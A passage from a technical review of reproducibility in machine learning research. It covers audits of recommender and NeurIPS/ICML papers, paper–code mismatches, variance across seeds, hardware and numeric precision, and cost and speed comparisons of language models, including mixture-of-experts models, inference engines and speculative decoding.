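The audit of SpectralCF comes closest to identifying a cause. Its developers had shared their division of the MovieLens film ratings into training and test data, and on this division its recall (the share of relevant items that it found) was 50% higher than that of the best simple method. But popular films were much more dominant in the test data than they would be in a random division. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach made new random divisions, as the paper had described, and tuned SpectralCF for them.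 Its recall in the top 20 was 0.184, slightly below the 0.185 from recommending the most popular films and far below the 0.291 of the best simple method. The new tuning should have helped SpectralCF, so its earlier advantage very probably came from the original division.

Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) extended the study in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* and reported that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

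*A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) covers 13 papers on systems that try to infer what a user wants. Only 5 had shared the materials needed to reproduce them, and the published results could be reproduced for only some of those 5. Some papers used the same name for differently preprocessed versions of a dataset. According to *Eval4DiRec* (2026), Benigni and colleagues could fully reproduce only a minority of the results they tested for recommenders based on diffusion models, which generate outputs by removing noise step by step. Well-tuned simpler baselines often outperformed these recommenders.

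*Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) reviewed 51 reproducibility papers from the field's main conference between 2020 and 2025 and concluded that the papers had improved transparency and documentation. But they relied on a limited set of datasets, algorithms and evaluation methods, and many added new models or measures instead of strictly repeating the original experiment.

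### Reproducing results from papers

Raff tested whether a paper's text is enough to rebuild its method. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), he reports trying to implement 255 papers published from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the original code. He succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. Papers that specified their hyperparameters were more likely to be reproducible, but the release of code, which he did not use, made no significant difference. He emailed questions about 50 papers to their authors and succeeded with 22 of the 26 whose authors replied, but only 1 of the 24 whose authors did not.

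Raff's results are limited because he made all the attempts himself, chose papers that interested him and did not record why attempts failed. His standard was also too loose to detect most of the gaps in this field. He generally required 75% of a paper's claims to hold and, as a last resort, accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones. For claims of very large speedups, he required only the right order of magnitude, so a 300-fold speedup could confirm a claim of 700-fold. A paper could therefore pass even if a different training recipe had shifted its accuracy by two points.

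Researchers can now run larger audits by using AI agents. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to check what materials accompanied 1,000 papers sampled from NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The classifier could fully verify the status of 687 papers.

| What the authors released | Share of the 687 papers |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 33% |
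| Code and data, but no weights | 44% |
| No code, but public data | 13% |
| Essential materials inaccessible | 5% |
| Not applicable (no experiments) | 5% |

For the 44% without weights, an outsider has to train the model before checking its score, so any mistake in the recipe affects the result. Documentation of computing requirements was worse. Salunkhe and colleagues studied 100 papers more closely and could take the computation needed for the main result directly from only 20.

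They then asked four AI agents to reproduce one central result from each of the 100 papers. The best agent for each group succeeded with 41% of the papers that had code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights and 15% of those without code. These rates don't measure how many papers are wrong, because a stronger agent might succeed much more often with the same papers. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, and the most common agent error was implementing the method without checking any part against the paper's numbers.

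SAI, a company that reviews research, tried to reproduce the 168 papers selected for talks at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report, it completed 105 reproductions and confirmed over 80% of the claims in only 8 papers, or about 8%. Another report, 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026), counts only the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, which raises the share to about 9%. Some reproductions failed because files were missing or software was incompatible, and four papers depended on models that are no longer online. These problems do not show that the original results were false.

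Auditors can also disagree with each other. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a public event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from ICML 2026. They fully reproduced 266 papers, about 12%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, or 11% of the total. The rate must be higher among papers that more than one team examined, since a conflict requires at least two teams.

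### Mismatches between papers and code

A result can be reproducible even when the code differs from the paper's description. Researchers who build a baseline from the description will then test a different model than those who run the released code.

*SciCoQA* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of mismatch between a paper and its code. The code may use a different method from the paper, contain an important component that the paper leaves out, or lack a step that the paper describes. The definition excludes ordinary bugs, as well as differences in default hyperparameters if a user can select the paper's values. Some mismatches arise because one person writes the code and another the paper, or because nobody updates the text after a late change.

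Such mismatches appear to be common. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system to compare 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers with their code. Of these papers, 87 had code to examine, and the system reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of 7 per paper. It rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. It could locate the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of the papers.

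Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. The reported discrepancies are therefore mostly real, but the check did not measure how many the system missed.

The count also depends heavily on what an auditor treats as a problem. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, raised only 20 issues across 36 papers and 133 tables and figures. In their system, each paper's authors first state which results their code should reproduce and what its limitations are, and human reviewers approve each request. Iversen and colleagues also count missing code and technical bugs. The difference between 7 discrepancies per paper and about one issue for every two papers is therefore not evidence that one conference has better code.

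Some mismatches concern the property that a paper advertises. 程 describes a paper from the SAI audit whose main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters. In the released model, the trained share was 6.31%, about eight times as large. A benchmark table that compared methods by accuracy at a given number of trained parameters would misplace this model.

### From a difference to its effect

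None of these counts shows how much a mismatch changes a score. *ReproBridge* (2026), which introduces a system for turning papers into reproducible tasks, records 238 contradictions between papers and code. In one case, the learning rate was 0.0001 in the paper and 0.001 in the code. A tenfold change can ruin a model or make hardly any difference, so *ReproBridge* treats the contradictions only as possible causes of deviation, whose effects have to be measured with controlled comparisons.

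Comparing two released networks shows one gap between them, but not how much of it comes from the idea, implementation, training recipe, tuning or chance. An audit can identify some of the differences and occasionally calculate the effect of one. For example, it can calculate how ResNet V2's larger input images affect FLOPs, but no comparable formula exists for accuracy.

A large audit can give a sense of the combined effect of differences other than the method itself. Blalock and colleagues collected published results for ResNet-50 pruned by the same basic rule, removing the smallest weights. The papers differed in implementation, pruning schedule and further training. Their results varied nearly as much as those of different pruning methods, so a typical gap between two methods in this literature is weak evidence that one has the better rule. It is unclear which of the differences between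 the papers caused the variation.

To isolate the effect of the learning rate, Blalock and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-56 with different learning rates, then pruned each copy in two ways. Global pruning removes the smallest weights anywhere in the network, while layerwise pruning removes the smallest weights within each layer. The two methods gave similar accuracy on the first copy, but global pruning gave higher accuracy on the second at high levels of pruning.

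Many pruning papers try to correct for different starting networks by reporting only the change in accuracy, but this did not work here. By that measure, layerwise pruning of the second copy appeared to beat global pruning of the first, although it never beat global pruning when both started from the same copy.

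## Repeated training of one model across seeds, software and hardware

To interpret a controlled comparison like this one, researchers also need to know how much a score varies when they make no deliberate changes. They can measure this by training the same network several times with the same recipe.

### Why identical code gives different results

Training deliberately uses random numbers to set the initial weights, order the data, alter the training images and choose which values dropout sets to zero. Fixing the seed makes these choices the same in every run.

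Two runs with the same seed can still differ, because computers round the result of every addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits:

(1000 + 4) + 4 → 1000 + 4 → 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) → 1000 + 8 → 1010

When a computer adds floating-point numbers, the result can depend on the order. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a short program adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different results.

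A GPU divides long sums among many parallel threads, so the order of addition can change from run to run. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes how this happens in training. Some routines add each thread's result to a shared total as soon as the thread finishes. Libraries also time several routines for the same calculation at the start of a run and keep the fastest, which may differ between runs. Programs often prepare data in several parallel processes, and the order in which these finish can change the order of the training data even when the seed is fixed. A different GPU or library version may also use different routines.

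The first rounding differences are tiny, but they can grow because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

### Variation in accuracy and in individual predictions

Pham and colleagues trained six image classifiers in sets of 16 runs, with and without fixed seeds. With fixed seeds, WRN-28-10, a wide residual network, scored between 77.3% and 80.2% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. This 2.9-point range was the network's widest across 11 combinations of library versions, and its narrowest was 1.6 points. Fixing the seeds reduced the standard deviation only from 0.8 points to 0.7.

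Seeds mattered much more for LeNet5, a small network that recognises digits. Without fixed seeds, its accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%, because four of the 16 runs learned almost nothing. With fixed seeds, the range was 1.2 points. This narrow range is partly misleading because every run started from the same weights, so a researcher would not have discovered that other initial weights can fail.

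With fixed seeds, the time ResNet-56 took to reach the version with the best validation accuracy also varied, from 2,986 to 7,324 seconds. Most of this difference probably comes from when in training the best version appeared, and little from the speed of the machine. When Pham and colleagues instead chose the version with the lowest validation loss, the slowest run took only 16% longer than the fastest.

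Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, trained networks with only algorithmic noise (from random initial weights, data order and augmentation), with only implementation noise (from software and hardware), and with both. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.10 points with algorithmic noise, 0.05 with implementation noise and 0.10 with both. The 0.10 figure is close to the 0.14 points that Wightman and colleagues found across seeds.

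Individual predictions varied far more than accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues measured churn, the share of test images on which two trained networks give different answers. For ResNet-50, churn was 14.9% with algorithmic noise alone and 14.7% with implementation noise alone. Accuracy stayed nearly constant because each network correctly classified about as many images that the other got wrong. Churn with both kinds of noise was about the same or only slightly higher, so removing just one kind barely reduces it.

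Accuracy on parts of the data also varied more than overall accuracy. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the standard deviation of accuracy on the most variable class was 23 times that of overall accuracy. On photographs of celebrities, the network's false-negative rate varied 4.6 times as much for men as for everyone. Zhuang and colleagues link this to the small number of men among the positive training examples.

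But small numbers of test images may explain much of this variation. The standard deviation of an error rate is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of images. Men make up 5.7% of the positive training examples, and if their share of the test data is similar, this alone would make their error rate vary about 4.2 times as much as the overall rate. Pham and colleagues report a similar case, in which WRN-28-10's accuracy on camels ranged from 38.1% (8 of 21 images) to 90.5% (19 of 21). Such variation still matters to anyone who relies on a single trained network, but it isn't good evidence that training is especially unstable for small groups.

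### Changing the hardware or the framework

The spread can be larger when the computer also changes. In *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023) ran three small example programs on 13 types of processor with four software packages. They set the programs to run deterministically and repeated each combination five times, which gave 780 results.

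Accuracy varied by more than 6 points for two of the programs, one that classified film reviews and one that detected credit card fraud. The third, which recognised MNIST digits, always scored above 99%. For the film reviews, the range exceeded 8 points on GPUs with one pair of software packages because of a bug in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines. NVIDIA fixed the bug in June 2021, but a TensorFlow package from July 2022 still contained the old version. After Coakley and colleagues rebuilt the package with a newer cuDNN, repeated runs gave identical results. The 8-point range therefore reflects a software fault as well as ordinary rounding.

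*CrossedWires* (Zvyagin, Brettin and colleagues, 2021) compared PyTorch and TensorFlow by training 1,200 matched pairs of image classifiers with the same nominal architecture and hyperparameters. The largest accuracy gap within a pair was 68.1 points, and the median gap was between 4.2 and 8.4 points, depending on the architecture.

These gaps are larger than a change of framework would typically produce, because the search program looked for hyperparameters that maximized them. In the most extreme pair, the TensorFlow network reached 78.2%, while the PyTorch network stayed at 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. With the best settings for each framework, the gap was only 0.7 to 2.8 points. Each framework also used its own default method of drawing initial weights, so part of the difference comes from the training recipe. Zvyagin and colleagues had to remove an extra layer from PyTorch's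 version of VGG16 to make the architectures match. Without such checks, an architectural difference could easily be mistaken for a framework effect.

### Effects on rankings

Whether this variation matters for a benchmark depends on how far apart the models' scores are. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, trained ten image classifiers on six datasets, with ten seeds each. They picked one run of each model at random, ranked the models, and repeated this 1,000 times.

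On MNIST, where most models had error rates below 1%, the ranking changed greatly from one draw to the next. It was more stable on CIFAR-100. The scores of different models overlapped about as much when each model had its own tuned hyperparameters as when all used settings from a paper on ResNets, so more careful tuning didn't remove the need for repeated runs.

Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent argue that fixing the seed makes a number easy to reproduce but limits the conclusion to that seed. A researcher who always uses the same seed will get the same MNIST ranking, even if most other seeds would give a different one.

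In an example with larger gaps from Pham and colleagues, ResNet-56 averaged 91.2% and ResNet-38 averaged 90.3% over 16 runs with fixed seeds. But the worst run of ResNet-56 scored 90.4% and the best run of ResNet-38 scored 91.4%, so a researcher who trained each network once could have found a one-point advantage for the weaker one. If scores are normally distributed, their effect size implies that comparing single runs would give the wrong order about 11% of the time.

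Few researchers checked for this at the time. Pham and colleagues found that only 19.5% of 225 recent papers that trained networks used several identical runs.

### Why the figures disagree

The studies appear to disagree about whether chance is worth a twentieth of a point or several points, but they measured different things.

| Study | What varied | Measure | Result in points |
|---|---|---|---|
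| Pham and colleagues | Implementation noise, with fixed seeds | Range of 16 runs | Up to 2.9 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Algorithmic noise, implementation noise or both | Standard deviation of accuracy | 0.05 to 0.91 |
| Coakley and colleagues | Processor and software package | Range across 52 environments | Above 6 on two of three tasks |
| Zvyagin and colleagues | Framework and its defaults | Gap within a pair, after a search for large gaps | Median 4.2 to 8.4, maximum 68.1 |

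A range is always larger than a standard deviation, and it tends to grow with the number of runs. For 16 normally distributed scores, the expected range is about 3.5 standard deviations. The 2.9-point range for WRN-28-10 thus corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.7, the figure to use in the standard-error formula given earlier.

The number of test images also affects how much scores vary. If two equally good networks disagree on a share d of the images, with one right and the other wrong, the gap between their scores on N images has a standard deviation of about √(d/N). With d = 0.15, this is 0.77 percentage points for the 2,500 images Pham and colleagues tested on and 0.17 points for the 50,000 in ImageNet's usual evaluation set. Test size alone could therefore account for much of the difference between their results and the ImageNet results of Zhuang and colleagues.

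### Repeated answers from language models

A language model can also give different answers to the same question without being retrained. At temperature 0, a setting that always selects the most probable next token, its output should be the same every time. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

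A language model's answer to a request can depend on how busy the server is. The server processes several users' requests together, and the routines that produce text divide their sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Many people attribute the variation to the unpredictable timing of parallel threads, as in training, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is wrong because the routines normally add numbers in a fixed order for a given input. When Thinking Machines Lab used batch-invariant routines, which keep the same order of addition for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. According to *Vosti* (2026), the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results can also change the output, so these routines alone aren't always enough.

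The order of addition matters more at lower numerical precision. Most language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. In BF16, 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1 comes to 1.0078 if the computer adds the two small numbers first, but to 1 if it adds 0.0016 to 1 and then adds 0.0027. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy, in points, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

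| Model | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 |

The 9.15 points amount to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points, although changing the settings altered some part of over 90% of its answers, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

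The first two models in the table write long chains of reasoning, which gives small differences more chances to change a token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that token probabilities varied mainly when they were between 0.1 and 0.9. The amount of variation was similar across four models and several kinds of GPU. They infer that models differ in stability because some write longer answers or are less certain of their next token.

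One changed token can alter the rest of a model's answer. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that a model produced alone with answers it produced alongside other requests. Usually hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but almost none matched after it. The comparison was position by position, so a single extra word would make the rest of the answer count as a mismatch, even if the meaning stayed the same.

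Averaging reduces the problem. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers per AIME problem at temperature 0.7, the standard deviation of the first model's mean accuracy across six settings fell to 0.4 points in BF16. It was 0.7 points in FP32, so higher precision showed no benefit there.

Recent benchmark reports show the same contrast between stable averages and unstable answers. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tests whether language models can operate particle physics software and includes five repeats for each of ten models. The overall score had an average standard deviation of 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 49 of 280 pass-or-fail results changed in at least one repeat. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, almost 90% of results varied by less than a point over three sampled runs. Results varied most on a benchmark with 100 questions, where the standard deviation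 averaged 3.1 points. For agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that the spread over ten runs never shrank at temperature 0 and sometimes grew.

### The cost of deterministic software

Deterministic software is slower because it can't always use the fastest routine. Zhuang and colleagues found that the slowdown in training depended on the network and the GPU. On a V100 GPU, deterministic training took 1.01 times as much GPU time as normal training for MobileNet and 1.85 times as much for VGG-19. The largest slowdown was 7.46 times, for a small network with large 7×7 filters on an older P100.

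Measurements for language models vary just as widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) covers SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) times single steps of text generation, and *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system with its own deterministic routines.

| Source | Test | Time relative to normal |
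|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 short answers | 1.6 |
| LMSYS | 256 requests of various lengths | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Gond and colleagues | 11 requests, only one of which had to be deterministic | 2.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | One generation step for 32 requests | 4.6 |
| *EigenAI* | Complete answers | 1.02 |

Researchers proposing alternatives to batch-invariant routines reported the two highest figures, and the system's developers reported the lowest. Zhao and colleagues pad every batch to the same size so that the ordinary fast routines always add in the same order. This reduced the time for a generation step from 4.6 to 1.7 times normal. Yuan and colleagues report that running everything in FP32 roughly doubles both time and memory.

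Batch-invariant routines and padding make answers repeatable only on the same hardware and software. Two laboratories with different GPUs can get different scores even if each laboratory's own scores are perfectly repeatable. FP32 makes such differences much rarer but does not rule them out.

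## Cost measures and speed comparisons of language models

Researchers usually report a language model's cost as its parameter count, FLOPs or speed. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) argued that these measures can rank the same models differently, so reporting only one can make a model look more efficient than it is. Newer measurements on language models support their argument.

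### How cost measures contradict each other

A standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has separate weights in each layer. The Universal Transformer reuses one set of weights in every layer, so it has few parameters but performs as many operations as a standard network of the same depth. The Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it has many parameters but performs few operations.

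Dehghani and colleagues plotted model quality against number of parameters, FLOPs and speed. The Universal Transformer had high quality for its number of parameters but low quality for its FLOPs. The Switch Transformer was worse than a standard transformer with the same number of parameters, but better than one with the same FLOPs or speed.

In vision transformers, the parameter count can rise as other cost measures fall. These networks cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Larger patches mean fewer tokens and less computation, but slightly more weights in the layer that converts patches into tokens. Dehghani and colleagues measured one network with four patch sizes.

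| Patch size in pixels | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| 16 × 16 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| 32 × 32 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 |
| 64 × 64 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

The last network has 10% more parameters than the first, but needs about 1/84 of the operations and 1/65 of the time.

FLOPs and speed can also rank models differently, as they did for EfficientNet-B4 and ResNet-50. One reason is depth, because a GPU can calculate the values within a layer in parallel but has to calculate the layers one after another. Dehghani and colleagues compared a 48-layer vision transformer with a wider, shallower one that had similar numbers of parameters and FLOPs. The deeper network was clearly the better choice when judged by parameters or FLOPs, but not by time per image.

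*Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) reports that a smaller model sometimes takes longer to respond than a larger one, and that models of equal size can differ in response time because of their ratio of depth to width. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) reports that among small language models, deep, narrow ones were generally more accurate for their number of parameters. But with a limit of 3 seconds per response, the most accurate model tested had only 12 layers. The best ratio of depth to width generally rose with the time allowed.

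Researchers often try to make a comparison fair by giving both models the same number of parameters or FLOPs, but this can put one of them at a disadvantage. Matching parameters penalises a mixture-of-experts model, which is designed to have many parameters but use only a few at a time. Matching FLOPs can make the baseline too small. Dehghani and colleagues give the example of Perceiver IO, a network that saves computation by shortening its input. Its FLOP-matched baseline, a version of the language model BERT, had 20 million parameters in 6 layers, while Perceiver IO had 425 million in 40 layers.

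Training cost is also easy to misread. A new method that nearly matches an old one after much less training may be no improvement, because the old method's developers may not have tuned it to train quickly. Dehghani and colleagues reproduce an example in which a large ResNet with a short training schedule was ahead early on but finished with much lower accuracy than the same network with a long schedule. They recommend plotting quality against every available cost measure and limiting claims of efficiency to the tested setup.

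### Newer measurements of mixture-of-experts models

A formula in *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025) helps explain why a lower FLOP count may not make a model faster:

throughput = (FLOPs per second) / (FLOPs per token)

A language model's speed depends on how many floating-point operations (FLOPs) it needs to process an input and how many the hardware performs per second. A FLOP count measures only the first. The second depends on how well the model uses the hardware, and a design that needs fewer FLOPs may also perform fewer per second, so it isn't necessarily faster.

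Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model often slows training even when it barely changes the FLOPs. In *EMO* (2026), a paper on training such models, the number of experts grew from 8 to 128 while the number of active parameters, those used for each token, stayed the same. The FLOPs per training step therefore stayed about the same, but each step with 128 experts took 1.08 times as long as with 8 for models with 1.1 billion active parameters, and 1.72 times as long for models with 4 billion. *EMO* attributes the extra time to communication between GPUs, the memory needed for all the experts, and many small multiplications that leave the GPUs partly idle.

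*Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMoE, which has 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion of them for each token, with Llama-3.2-1B. Llama-3.2-1B uses a similar number of parameters per token, but it is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. OLMoE was about 10% slower on a laptop and about 31% slower on a small computer with 8 GB of memory, where it also used 2.1 times as much energy per token.

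Alfarizy and colleagues conclude that the cost on such small devices depends on total parameters rather than active ones. This seems too strong for speed, since OLMoE was only 31% slower than Llama-3.2-1B despite having about five times as many total parameters. The conclusion fits memory use better, since OLMoE reached the device's memory limit.

Verma found a larger gap on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Qwen3-4B is a dense model with 4 billion parameters.

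| Model | Accuracy on 256 mathematics problems | Tokens per second | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.58% | 12,767 | about 17 GB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93.75% | 4,618 | about 70 GB |

The larger model solved three more problems than the smaller one, but it ran at little more than a third of the speed and used four times the memory. A comparison by active parameters would have suggested that it needed slightly less compute. The two models also differ in training, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the mixture-of-experts design.

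Energy use per token depended more on the number of simultaneous requests than on the model. Qwen3-8B used 4.70 joules per generated token when handling one request at a time and 0.10 joules when handling 64. Among the five model versions that Verma tested with single requests, the highest energy use per token was only about three times the lowest.

### Inference engines

An inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, is the software that runs a trained language model. It groups requests into batches, manages memory and chooses the GPU routines. The choice of engine can affect speed far more than the choice of model.

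Verma ran Qwen3-8B in three ways on the same 256 mathematics problems and the same type of GPU. A standard Hugging Face program produced 24.1 tokens per second when it handled one problem at a time and 653.5 in batches of 32. vLLM, which adds new requests to the batch as others finish, produced 13,392.5, over 550 times the one-at-a-time speed.

Batching probably accounts for most of this difference. In a separate test on vLLM alone, Qwen3-8B produced 139.6 tokens per second with one request at a time and 17,686 with continuous batching, a 127-fold increase. A paper that runs its own model on a modern engine and the baseline in a simple loop could therefore report a large speedup even if its model is no faster.

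Readers often can't tell which engine a paper used to run its language models. Verma cites a 2026 survey of papers that ran language models locally. Of the papers that released no code, only about 36% named the engine.

### A comparison that changed the engine version

Different versions of the same engine can also distort a comparison. Verma's first speed test ran Qwen3-8B on vLLM 0.11 and Qwen3.5-9B on vLLM 0.23. Qwen3-8B uses full attention, in which every layer stores information about every earlier token. Qwen3.5-9B is a hybrid, and many of its layers keep a running summary of fixed size instead. The hybrid appeared faster in this first test.

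The order of the two models reversed when Verma then ran them on vLLM 0.23, with eight long prompts at a time and short answers. With these settings, most of the work was processing the prompts.

| Prompt length in tokens | Qwen3-8B, tokens per second | Qwen3.5-9B, tokens per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 93,115 | 35,114 | 2.65 |
| 16,000 | 140,975 | 37,055 | 3.80 |
| 28,000 | 179,737 | 34,835 | 5.16 |

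Even when both models run on the same version of vLLM, the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention, because the models differ in other ways and vLLM may support one design better than the other.

The test also did not measure the benefit of the hybrid model's smaller memory needs. With the same memory setting, vLLM had room for 841,632 tokens of context with Qwen3.5-9B and 221,056 with Qwen3-8B. A server could therefore handle about four times as many long requests at once with the hybrid model, but the speed test fixed the number at eight.

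The size of Qwen3-8B's lead is doubtful for another reason. A dense model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads. Qwen3-8B has about 6.9 billion parameters outside its vocabulary tables, so its speeds in the table imply between 1.3 and 2.5 quadrillion operations per second. An H100 peaks at about 1 quadrillion at the usual 16-bit precision. If the test ran on one H100, as Verma's memory test did, vLLM can't have processed every token from scratch.

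A possible explanation is prefix caching, in which an engine stores its results for a piece of text and reuses them when that text appears again. Qwen3.5-9B's speeds are below the hardware limit. If vLLM reused results for only one of the models, the software still differed between the models in the rerun.

### How speculative decoding saves time

A language model normally generates one token per pass through the network. When it processes few requests at once, reading the weights from memory takes up much of each pass, so checking several tokens in one pass takes only slightly longer than producing one. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this by having a small model, the drafter, propose several tokens, which the large target model then checks in a single pass.

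Suppose the drafter proposes five tokens and the target rejects the fourth. The target keeps the first three and replaces the fourth with its own, so one step yields four tokens.

If the target always chooses the most probable token, it accepts a draft token only when the two models' choices agree. If it samples its tokens, it uses a rule that leaves the distribution of its answers unchanged. Let p be the target's probability for a proposed token and q the drafter's. The target accepts the token with probability

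min(1, p/q)

After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(p − q, 0). Drafting should therefore affect speed but not the quality of the answers.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, express the speedup in terms of three quantities. Let τ be the average number of tokens that a step yields, including the one that the target supplies. Let λ_step be the time for a complete step, including drafting and checking, and λ_base the target's ordinary time per token. Speculative decoding takes λ_step/τ per token, so the speedup is

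S = λ_base / (λ_step / τ) = τ × (λ_base / λ_step)

For two drafters A and B with the same target and workload, A is faster only if

τ_A / τ_B > λ_step,A / λ_step,B

Many papers emphasise τ, which Zhou and colleagues call the acceptance length, because it is easier to measure than throughput. But τ leaves out the time spent drafting. Eagle-3 drafts token by token, while DFlash drafts a whole block at once. On the five benchmarks with the least predictable text, Eagle-3 had a longer acceptance length than DFlash (3.67 against 3.19) but a smaller speedup (2.05 against 2.24). Eagle-3 gained 15% more tokens per step than DFlash, but the formula implies that each step took about 26% longer.

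### Published, re-measured and retrained drafters

Zhou and colleagues used this framework to measure how much of the published difference between drafters comes from their designs. They compared four drafters for the target model Qwen3-8B in three stages. The gap in the table is the speedup of the fastest drafter minus that of the slowest. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MT-Bench a set of open-ended conversation prompts.

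| Stage | What the drafters have in common | Gap on GSM8K | Gap on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | The target model | 4.60 | 1.36 |
| Re-measurement of released drafters | Also the engine, GPUs and test settings | 2.84 | 0.85 |
| Retraining | Also the training data | 1.53 | 0.23 |

The published gap shrank by about 38% on both benchmarks when all the drafters were re-measured in the same version of SGLang, with the same rule for accepting tokens and the same ordinary decoding speed as the reference. The published results had used different acceptance rules. Domino's code, for example, drew one token from each model and accepted the draft token only if the two matched, which on average accepts no more tokens than the standard rule and usually fewer.

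Re-measurement can't correct for differences in training. The published drafters were trained on datasets of very different sizes, such as 800,000 examples for DFlash and 2.4 million for DFlare, a related design. For the third stage, Zhou and colleagues had the target model answer one set of prompts and trained every drafter on the answers. This removed another 28% of the published gap on GSM8K and 46% on MT-Bench, leaving a third of the gap on GSM8K and a sixth on MT-Bench.

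Much of this last change came from a stronger baseline. When the target model always chose the most probable token, Eagle-3's acceptance length on GSM8K was 3.23 in the published results, 3.26 when re-measured, and 6.42 after retraining. The published number was accurate, but the drafter could do much better with other training data. That number came from the paper on DFlash, a competing method, not from Eagle-3's developers.

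Some of the narrowing may be due to a change in DFlare's design rather than to the equalised training. DFlare normally has seven layers, but Zhou and colleagues retrained it with five to match most of the other drafters, and its acceptance length fell on most benchmarks.

Eagle-3 still kept its single layer, smaller vocabulary and own learning rate, and it had about 400 million parameters compared with roughly 1.7 billion for DFlash. Each drafter also kept its own training objective. The 1.53 gap is therefore between complete recipes, and Zhou and colleagues did not run a new, equal hyperparameter search for each drafter. Both target models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, are from the same family.

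Zhou and colleagues have their own competing method, DCore, which combines parts of three earlier drafters. The table's gaps exclude DCore, so the narrowing does not depend on its performance. Among the retrained drafters, DCore had the highest average speed in 15 of 24 settings with one request at a time, but it led the next-best drafter by only 0.3% to 2.8%. The researchers chose its components in a search that used the same ten benchmarks, mostly with single runs, so some of this lead may be luck. When the drafter sampled its tokens instead of choosing the most probable ones, another method, DSpark, was fastest in all eight settings.

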